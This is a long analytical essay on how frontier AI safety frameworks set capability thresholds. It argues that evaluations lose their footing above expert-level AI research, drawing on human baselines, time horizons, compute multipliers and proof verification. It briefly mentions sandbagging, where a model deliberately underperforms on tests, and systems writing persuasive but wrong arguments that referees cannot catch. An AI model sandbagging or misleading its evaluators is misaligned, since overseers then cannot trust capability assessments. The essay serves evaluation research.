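# The limits of capability evaluations above human-expert AI research

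## What capability thresholds require of evaluations

In frontier safety frameworks, the developers of the most capable AI systems say how they will test those systems for dangerous abilities and what they will do when they find one. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that itself tests AI systems for such abilities. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but parts of them have since been written into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to much the same.

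In most frameworks, the developer names an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and chooses a test for it. The developer also says in advance which safeguard will follow if a system turns out to have that ability, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), limits on use, or a halt to development. The test is a *capability evaluation*, usually a set of scored tasks meant to show what a system can do. The level of ability that calls for the safeguard is a *capability threshold*. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development.

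AI research is special among the listed abilities because a system that does it well can speed up the development of all the others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this as a reason for testing it ahead of research in energy, robotics or weapons. The thresholds for AI research stop at or near *expert level*, the point at which a system does AI research as well as the best human researchers. Different writers have separately made parts of an argument that the thresholds have to stop there because no tests are available above that level.

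### A threshold in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A system at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A system at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. It can decide whether the system has crossed a capability threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. Company leadership makes the final decision.

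OpenAI faced a hard case under this procedure in the summer of 2026. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human involvement. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models, with the largest planned run still on hold. An earlier security incident involving the software platform Hugging Face was also a reason for the slowdown. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra above the threshold, making it the first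 model the company had classified as Critical in cybersecurity.

In early August, OpenAI had only lost its *rule-out*, the evidence that Astra lacked the ability, but that was enough to trigger the safeguards. By September, it believed it had evidence that Astra had the ability. Frameworks depend on rule-outs far more often than on evidence that a model has an ability, because every release without the stronger safeguards relies on a rule-out.

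### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Passing a test shows that a system can do at least that task, but failing one is much weaker evidence that it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) builds its case around this asymmetry. Its best example, now old, comes from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory flaws. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and working steps. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If a framework had set its threshold at half the flaws, the first result would have cleared a model that was already well past it.

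Suppose, for simplicity, that ability is a single quantity. Let *C* be the most a system can do, *M* the most that testers have got it to do, and *T* the threshold. Testers cannot elicit more ability than the system has, so *M* ≤ *C*. If *M* ≥ *T*, then *C* ≥ *T*, and the system has crossed the threshold. But a developer that wants to release the system without further safeguards needs to know that *C* < *T*, and *M* < *T* does not establish this. The developer must also show that *C* − *M*, the ability that testing missed, is smaller than *T* − *M*, the distance from the measured ability to the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart say that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited all that a model can do.

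OpenAI accepts this point in its framework, which treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Yet the framework also allows the advisory group to conclude from scores below the indicative thresholds that a model is neither High nor Critical and that no further action is needed. OpenAI makes this conclusion more defensible by testing versions of its models that hardly ever refuse, with the best scaffolding it has, in order to shrink *C* − *M*. But inferring that a capability is absent because tests did not find it still requires judgement that scores cannot replace.

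Developers have made that step safer by leaving a margin. They test something much easier than the threshold and reason that a system that cannot manage a small piece of research cannot do a researcher's whole job. This worked reasonably well for some years, but it assumes that the easier ability always arrives first and with enough warning. Barnett and Thiergart doubt both assumptions. Anthropic's early policy called for a margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale before the next round of tests. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence, according to the running log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026).

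Easy tests also become less useful as systems improve. A test is *saturated* when systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and evaluators then have no failures to cite as evidence that a system lacks a capability. Anthropic was in a similar position by February 2026. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research, which is well below expert level, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

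The other remedy is to draw out more of what the model can do, for example by training it further on worked examples of the task. This would help even against *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply examples of abilities that no human has, so the method fails at about the level where the highest thresholds would need it. They are more hopeful about misuse by people, where testers need only draw out more than an attacker could, but a system that acts on its own may use abilities that its testers never found.

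### Where the levels come from

If a model completes 60% of a set of research tasks, whether that is alarming depends on how hard the tasks are. Testers usually find out by giving the tasks to people. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same task, which testers use to establish its difficulty or set the pass mark. One of Anthropic's earlier tests of autonomy based its level on "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". Testers often score the system's output against a *reference solution*, which is a known correct answer or result. Where they have none, they ask experts to grade the output.

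The thresholds are also defined by comparison with people at different levels of seniority. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers a model that can help someone with an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one covers a model that can replace a world-leading weapons specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their situation in 2024.

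Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names a level of AI research ability above its top threshold. Anthropic's top threshold, in the version effective from July 2026, is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably stems from automation. OpenAI's is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR, also has critical levels for machine-learning research. METR describes the danger that such levels address across the industry as the automation of research "at an expert-human level".

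### The argument

Whether anyone could add such a level is the question that the following argument answers in the negative.

1. A threshold works only if a test can show on which side of it a system lies.
2. Tests get their levels of difficulty from human performance.
3. Testers score the results against known solutions, or have experts judge them.
4. Above expert level, neither human performance nor known solutions and expert judgement are available.
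5. No other scale fills the gap.
6. A safety framework needs thresholds above expert level.

The conclusion is that safety frameworks have no working thresholds where the risk is greatest.

The claims about difficulty, scoring and other scales (premises 2 to 5) concern measurement, and a good enough test could refute them. The claim that frameworks need higher thresholds (premise 6) concerns policy, so someone could accept all the claims about measurement and still think the frameworks are complete as they are. Premise 1 concerns both measurement and policy, because what a threshold has to do depends on the rule that a developer attaches to it.

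That first premise has the most support in print. *Barnett and Thiergart* give the general reason in their account of upper bounds. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes a similar complaint about a single threshold, objecting that OpenAI has not said what counts as a generation of improvement, how to equate one release with another, or how long "several months" is. Anthropic concedes part of the point in its own policy, saying that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a system has passed a threshold. The question is now a practical one for OpenAI, since EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in November that the company's newest model is one step below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections for evaluations of Critical ability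 in biology and cybersecurity, but under self-improvement it has one for High and one for "additional informational assessments". These headings fit the suspicion that tests for the top level are scarce, but they do not prove it, since OpenAI may also weigh other evidence.

Still, premise 1 is too strong as stated. In August OpenAI acted on Astra without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold. A rule that treats "cannot rule out" as "crossed" needs no conclusive test, and a developer could write the same rule for any level. But the rule causes problems with the next model and the next threshold up. If no test can rule out an ability, every later system counts as having it, and the threshold no longer distinguishes one system from another. Precaution can therefore make a single threshold workable, but not a series of thresholds with separate safeguards, which is what the argument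 says is impossible.

Premises 2 and 3 describe most present tests fairly, but the argument needs them to hold for any adequate test, and only the claim that no other scale exists would justify extending them that far. Premise 4 makes two claims. The claim about baselines is close to true by definition, because once a system outperforms the best researchers, no individual's score marks the next level. The claim about scoring is more doubtful, because some results are hard to find but easy to check. A software exploit, for example, either works or does not, regardless of who wrote it. Barnett and Thiergart come closest to defending premise 4 when they argue that superhuman abilities leave testers without examples, but their point is about drawing an ability out of a model, which is a separate problem from scoring the result.

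Premise 5 is currently the most actively debated. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers base shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which needs no human baseline. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so the proposal carries some weight. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that such a limit would do good but that other ways of slowing development would do more. They object that developers could game the measure and, like Pachocki, note that perplexity is not tied to evaluations that anyone could act on. A developer may know that a model predicts text better than any before it and still not know what the model can do. The LessWrong post proposes a different replacement, a halt once systems reach a time horizon of two months. A time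 horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a system succeeds half the time, so this proposal again relies on the human yardstick of premise 2.

The usual reason given for premise 6 is speed. OpenAI justifies its Critical level by the worry that faster AI research could bring new abilities and risks more quickly than its present oversight could identify them, and nothing suggests that this worry ends once a system matches the best researchers. There is also a regulatory reason. The European code, as METR quotes it, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier for each risk that the model has not yet reached. A developer whose systems are still below expert level can meet this requirement with an expert-level tier. Once its systems pass that tier, it must define a new one, and the code gives no method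 for measuring it. However, a higher threshold might have nothing left to trigger if a developer already applies its strongest safeguards at expert level, or stops development there. Developers have also begun to ask for something other than a test result. Anthropic's policy now calls for a strong argument that a system is safe, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

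## Human baselines and where they end

Evaluators use the human baselines behind premise 2 either as a pass mark or as a unit of difficulty. A pass mark provides little information about a system that is already well past it. A unit of difficulty looks more promising for thresholds above expert level. Evaluators call a task that takes a skilled person eight hours an eight-hour task, and there is no obvious reason the scale couldn't extend to 800 or 8,000 hours.

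### Hours as a unit of difficulty

The best-known scale of this kind is METR's time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which a system succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long a system can work alone, though people often read it that way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the systems complete.

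METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it released in January 2026 has about 230 of them, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. If nobody finished a task, or nobody tried it, a researcher estimates the length instead. Each AI system then makes six to eight attempts at every task, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

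*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the system's horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, as the definition requires. The slope *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

In an invented case, *b* is 0.6 and the hardest part of the test is 12 tasks of eight hours each. A system with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds 65% of the time, so it passes about 8 of the 12. A system with a horizon of 64 hours succeeds 86% of the time and passes about 10. The second horizon is four times as long, but the evaluators see only two or three more passes. With one attempt per task, that gap is not much larger than chance variation, and the weaker system would do at least as well as the stronger one about one time in six. The gap shrinks at longer horizons. A third system with a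 horizon of 256 hours, again four times as long, would succeed 95% of the time and pass only one more task than the second.

Repeating the attempts is of limited help. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the information therefore comes from having many different tasks near the system's horizon, and a test whose hardest tasks are too easy for the system has no tasks in that range.

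Equal multiples of human time also don't always add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that fit, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Setting a threshold at 1,000 hours requires assuming that the scale has no such irregularity beyond the longest task tested.

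### How the long tasks ran out

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. The estimates had also become very sensitive to the choice of tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), Joel Becker of METR says that adding or removing a single task might have moved an earlier estimate from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

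METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine when METR altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The original estimate was higher because a few failures on very easy tasks forced a shallow slope on the fitted curve, and there were no tasks longer than 30 hours to correct the slope at the other end. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate to about seven hours.

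The human times are uncertain too, especially for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too long on average, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates.

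*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A forecaster can work with the doubling time, but a developer that has promised to stop at a certain horizon needs to know the horizon itself. The two-month limit proposed in the LessWrong post on OpenAI's red line would be well over 300 working hours, more than ten times the longest task in the collection.

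Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR could only estimate its time horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

By then, Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's own tests of AI research, and Anthropic fell back on asking 16 of its researchers when it ruled out entry-level automation. A weakness of both those tests and METR's was that they consisted largely of self-contained problems that a computer can score, and Opus 4.6 was particularly good at improving such scores.

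METR has since raised the ceiling of its task set by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. It published the new estimates on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

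The scale's upper limit was 16 hours for about six months, until somebody wrote longer tasks. During that time developers released new models, and evaluators had to judge them by other means. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it called the model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a single task, in which systems speed up the training of a small language model, and on what Anthropic had told it. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

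### The best human attempt as a pass mark

A baseline also marks the level a system has to beat. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, was an early attempt to set one for AI research. It consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, at which 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Whether AI had reached expert level depended on the time allowed. With two hours each, the best AI systems scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best system.

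The human lead did not last. METR kept five of the RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon collection, each with a pass mark. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate ranged from 0% to 50%. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, succeeded in every attempt on three of those four and in 86% of attempts on the other.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a harder pass mark and measures something narrower. *Research taste* is the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and TasteVal tests only the last two. The model under test proposes experiments and reads reports on them, while a second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code. This separates taste from programming skill, whereas RE-Bench measures the two together. The eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against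 hostile prompts. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours in all.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant literature for 4–16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, under the same limits as the models and without AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. With 24 experts for eight tasks, or three per task, each baseline is the best of only a few attempts, and more experts would probably have raised it.

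The main result is a *compute multiplier*, the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

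This is good evidence that AI has passed the best available experts at one component of research, under fairly favorable conditions. The tasks have quick, clear scores, which most frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in a variant of four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts produced none either, so the tasks may explain this as much as the models do.

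On other kinds of work, the best models still fall short of human standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR's November update also includes tasks that need judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer seeking evidence today that its model can't automate research could still look for it in work of this kind, though someone has to judge the results by hand. Models passed human baselines first on work that a computer can score.

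### Baselines that cost too much and baselines that cannot exist

People who say that evaluators are running out of human baselines may mean either of two limits. One is the expense of timing people on long tasks. Two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, that would cost about $380,000, and rarer specialists could raise the cost above $1 million. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also have to find experienced programmers willing to leave their jobs for a month.

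Costs like these are a serious obstacle for a nonprofit or a university group, but they are small for a company that trains frontier models. If such a company has tied its safeguards to a threshold, it is reasonable to expect it to pay. Few long baselines exist because they are expensive, but that does not show that baselines have to stop at expert level.

The calendar time a baseline takes is harder to shorten. A person who works full time puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Suppose horizons are now 40 hours and keep doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports. Someone who started a 2,000-hour task today would finish in a year, when horizons had reached about 400 hours. Evaluators could then use the result for about eight months before systems caught up. Someone who started a 4,000-hour task would finish in two years, about when horizons reached 4,000 hours, and any longer baseline would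 arrive too late to be useful. The trend may not hold, and evaluators could start several baselines at once. But a slower trend would only postpone the problem, because a baseline takes as long as its task while horizons grow exponentially.

The other limit, which is unrelated to money or time, is that a task no person could finish has no successful times from which to calculate its length. In such cases METR falls back on a researcher's estimate. This works tolerably for ordinary tasks because METR can compare some of its estimates with the times that people later took, but nobody could make that comparison for a task beyond human ability. An evaluator might call it a 10,000-hour task, but that number would not describe anything a person had done or could do. Failed attempts give only a lower bound. If ten experts each spend 500 hours and give up, the task takes more than 500 hours, by an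 unknown amount.

Premise 4 depends on this second limit, which applies to the unit more than to the pass mark. When a task has a continuous score, an expert's result is a usable baseline even if the expert doesn't finish. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks on which the best achievable score is far above what experts reach in the time allowed, so systems have room to exceed the expert baseline.

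The limit of human baselines is also higher than "expert level" suggests. People can do much more in a year than in a week, so a system that matches the best researchers on a week's work can still be compared with people on longer tasks. Evaluators have hardly tried to measure the wide range of work between expert level on short tasks and tasks that no human could do.

### Teams, longer budgets and scores above the best human

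One way to extend human baselines beyond individual experts is to time teams, since a group of researchers can do things that none of its members could do alone. But the length of a team's task is not simply the sum of its members' hours. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Much of a large research project can be divided in the same way, and its total hours then measure how much work it contains rather than how hard that work is.

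For the part of the work that can't be divided, a team baseline is meaningful but expensive. At the TasteVal rate, a single attempt at one task by ten researchers over six months would cost about $1.2 million in salaries. Work that people have already done is a cheaper source of baselines. METR's list of publications describes MirrorCode, an April 2026 test in which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line program. Evaluators can use the existing program as a large task without having anyone write it again. However, few research projects leave such a clear specification of what a second attempt should produce.

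Anthropic and OpenAI already define their top thresholds by a whole company's staff or pace of work, so a company-sized baseline can define a threshold above the individual expert. It is harder to see how such a baseline could define several thresholds, because nobody can rerun a company's history under controlled conditions. Measuring how long teams take to complete tasks probably extends the scale from the best researcher to the best research organisation.

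Evaluators can also restore a human lead by making the test longer, if people keep gaining from extra time after systems have stopped. RE-Bench is the clearest case, since systems that were far ahead of people at two hours were behind at 32. But the difference in how long people and systems keep improving has been shrinking. Jaffe and Sherburn found that only 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving their chosen submission after 30 of the 40 computing hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's runs. Longer tests also run into the calendar problem described above, which on present trends limits the longest baseline worth starting to about two years of human work.

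The remaining objection is the most damaging to premise 4. If a test has a continuous score, evaluators don't need a human who performs at the next level, because they can express that level as a multiple of the human one. A developer could set a threshold at a compute multiplier of 10, which a system would meet by getting as far as the best expert in a tenth of the computing time. No person performs at that level, but the measurement is still well defined. TasteVal already reports a multiplier above 1.

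Such a scale has its own ceiling. Once a model beats the expert's final score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score, so anything it achieves afterwards makes no difference. If a single useful experiment took an hour, no model could show a multiplier above 40 in direct comparison with an expert who used the full 40 hours. At the current doubling time, models would reach that limit in about a year. Jaffe and Sherburn partly avoid this by comparing recent models with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and converting the result into human units. Evaluators could extend the scale indefinitely by adding newer models as references, but human performance would supply only its starting point, and each new comparison would add its own error. This also counts against premise 2 as a claim about every possible test, because beyond the first comparison the levels come from AI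 systems. Capability indices, which a later section examines, take the idea further.

It is also unclear how to interpret scores above the human level. TasteVal's second measure, the *performance multiplier*, compares final scores and ignores how much compute each side used. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023 without accelerating, whereas the compute multiplier accelerated sharply at the end of 2025. Both measures come from the same runs and the same experts, but a developer using the compute multiplier would estimate that research ability was rising about five times as fast as the performance multiplier would suggest.

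Both measures can be right, since a small gain in final score can save a great deal of computing when further gains are hard to achieve. Deciding which matters for safety requires knowing how each relates to the speed of research at a company that has thousands of chips and has to choose its own problems. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the compute multiplier holds only for a given set of tasks, computing budget, coding system and group of experts. A developer could measure whether a system reaches a multiplier of 10, but would therefore still need a separate argument that the danger changes at that point.

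## Known solutions and the scoring of research

TasteVal can score a model above the best expert because a computer calculates each score from the result, so nobody has to know a better answer beforehand. Premise 3 leaves out such tests because it allows only two ways of scoring a result, comparison with a known solution and expert judgement. Testers also use mechanical checks, such as a program that verifies proofs, a measurement of how fast code runs, or the loss of a newly trained model. They can sometimes wait to see what comes of a result, such as whether other researchers build on it. These four ways of scoring differ a good deal in how well they work when a system is better than its testers.

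### Answer keys

FrontierMath, a set of 338 original mathematics problems, relies on reference solutions. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is correct. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. Tier 4, the top tier, has 43 problems, of which 41 are private and count towards the score. OpenAI's newest generation of models has saturated this tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model, or about one missed problem.

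An answer key can still grade a system that is better than the key's author, but it can't measure ability beyond a perfect score. Keys also contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, and in Tier 4 alone it corrected 12 and removed seven. Before then, a correct answer could have been marked wrong. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, AI helped find the errors in a review that was followed by a human check. This works as long as people can follow the corrections. If they can't, they can't tell whether the model or the key is wrong when the two disagree.

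A matching answer also doesn't show how the system reached it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who found the solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The model may have solved easier problems than he meant to set.

A tester can know the answer to a problem without having solved it. For example, a tester can multiply two very large primes and ask a system for the factors, which no person could work out from the product. A developer can also run an experiment, keep the result secret and ask a system to predict it. Testers can use such answers to measure ability beyond that of experts, but few research questions can be constructed by starting from the answer.

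### Checking and solving

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which every two rows agree in exactly half their places. Checking a proposed grid takes about 149 million comparisons of entries, across 222,778 pairs of rows, and anyone can do this in a moment with a short program on an ordinary laptop. The number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits, and for a long time nobody knew whether any of them met the condition. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provisionally lists the problem as solved by AI.

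How much easier it is to check a result than to produce it can depend on whether the tester accepts a small chance of error. If a system claims that *C* is the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices *A* and *B*, a tester can pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about *n*² steps. A wrong *C* passes at most half the time, so 20 repetitions bring the risk of missing it below one in a million. Chen (2026) proved in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* that if no risk is allowed, the number of steps needed to check the product grows as fast with *n* as the number needed to compute it.

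How many steps that multiplication requires was an open question until this autumn. The matrix multiplication exponent is the smallest power ω for which two *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied in roughly *n*^ω steps. The school method gives 3, and decades of work had lowered the best bound to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. On November 24 it followed with a 111-page paper proving that ω is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

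OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so a reader who trusts the kernel and understands the statement doesn't have to follow the argument. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran two separate checkers over its 95,910 declarations, all of which passed. Lean has also checked an even more famous result. Quanta Magazine reported that in September 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI found that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, which settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems.

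These results refute premise 3 as a claim about every possible test, and therefore also the half of premise 4 about scoring. Experts had failed to solve these problems for decades, but computers could verify the answers within weeks.

A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to work out how important the statement is. The 9/4 paper also contains a result on a separate 1970s question about how large a circuit must be to decide whether the items in a list are all different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed this result until two outside mathematicians read the proof. OpenAI's Lean code proved the result for a related kind of network, and Go Check Yourself had to add the formal step from that network to ordinary circuits.

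The October proof also needed interpretation. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the techniques in OpenAI's October release, traces the proof's main ingredients to earlier mathematics and describes their combination as new for this problem. The proof gave no explicit algorithm and no matrix size at which the method would save time. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) later reached the same bound with an explicit construction.

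### Judges and consequences

Experts usually judge what a result is worth. For them, as for computers, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a referee can often follow a proof they could never have found. The First Proof project relies on this. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never published, so each problem is known to have a solution and the solution can't be in a model's training data. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the project's second round, in which thirty referees reviewed 39 proofs by four AI systems without knowing who had written them. At least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems. The referees also assessed novelty, exposition and citations, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof, which no proof checker can do.

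The method becomes less reliable as the system surpasses the referees. They can only credit what they understand, and a much better system could write arguments that are persuasive but wrong, or correct but too long for anyone to finish reading. Referees also have to repeat their work for every new system. Epoch AI has suggested using the judging that professions already do, such as awarding best-paper prizes at conferences. That would supply experienced judges, but it wouldn't make them better than the people whose work they normally read.

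Research can be scored by its consequences even when no one understands why it works. A faster training method, for example, still saves computing time. But the evidence arrives late, and it is hard to separate the effects of the research from those of other changes made in the meantime. A developer that waits for this evidence may not learn whether a system had crossed a capability threshold until after the safeguards were due.

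### Tests made of unsolved problems

Evaluators can build a test from unsolved problems if a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this for testing ability far above expert level, and Epoch has built two such tests.

The older one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 problems at the end of July, each with its own checking program. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve each one, and an editorial board grades them from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that the need for a checking program excludes many important questions, because most of mathematics involves proving general statements rather than finding objects such as matrices. Some of the programs also check only for strong evidence. For example, a solver can demonstrate a new factoring method by factoring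 numbers too large for any known method to handle in the time allowed, which is convincing but doesn't prove that the method works in general.

Adamczewski and Bloom avoid both restrictions by asking for Lean proofs. Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. A system can prove or disprove a conjecture. It gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours, and works alone with an offline library of papers. The checker accepts only a proof of the exact statement with no extra assumptions, since a capable system might otherwise redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

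This is better evidence than a company's announcement of a breakthrough. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and leave out failures, the cost, and how much people helped. Even the people involved can't always tell how much the AI contributed. After a team solved a well-known problem in algebra with AI, one author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI later introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

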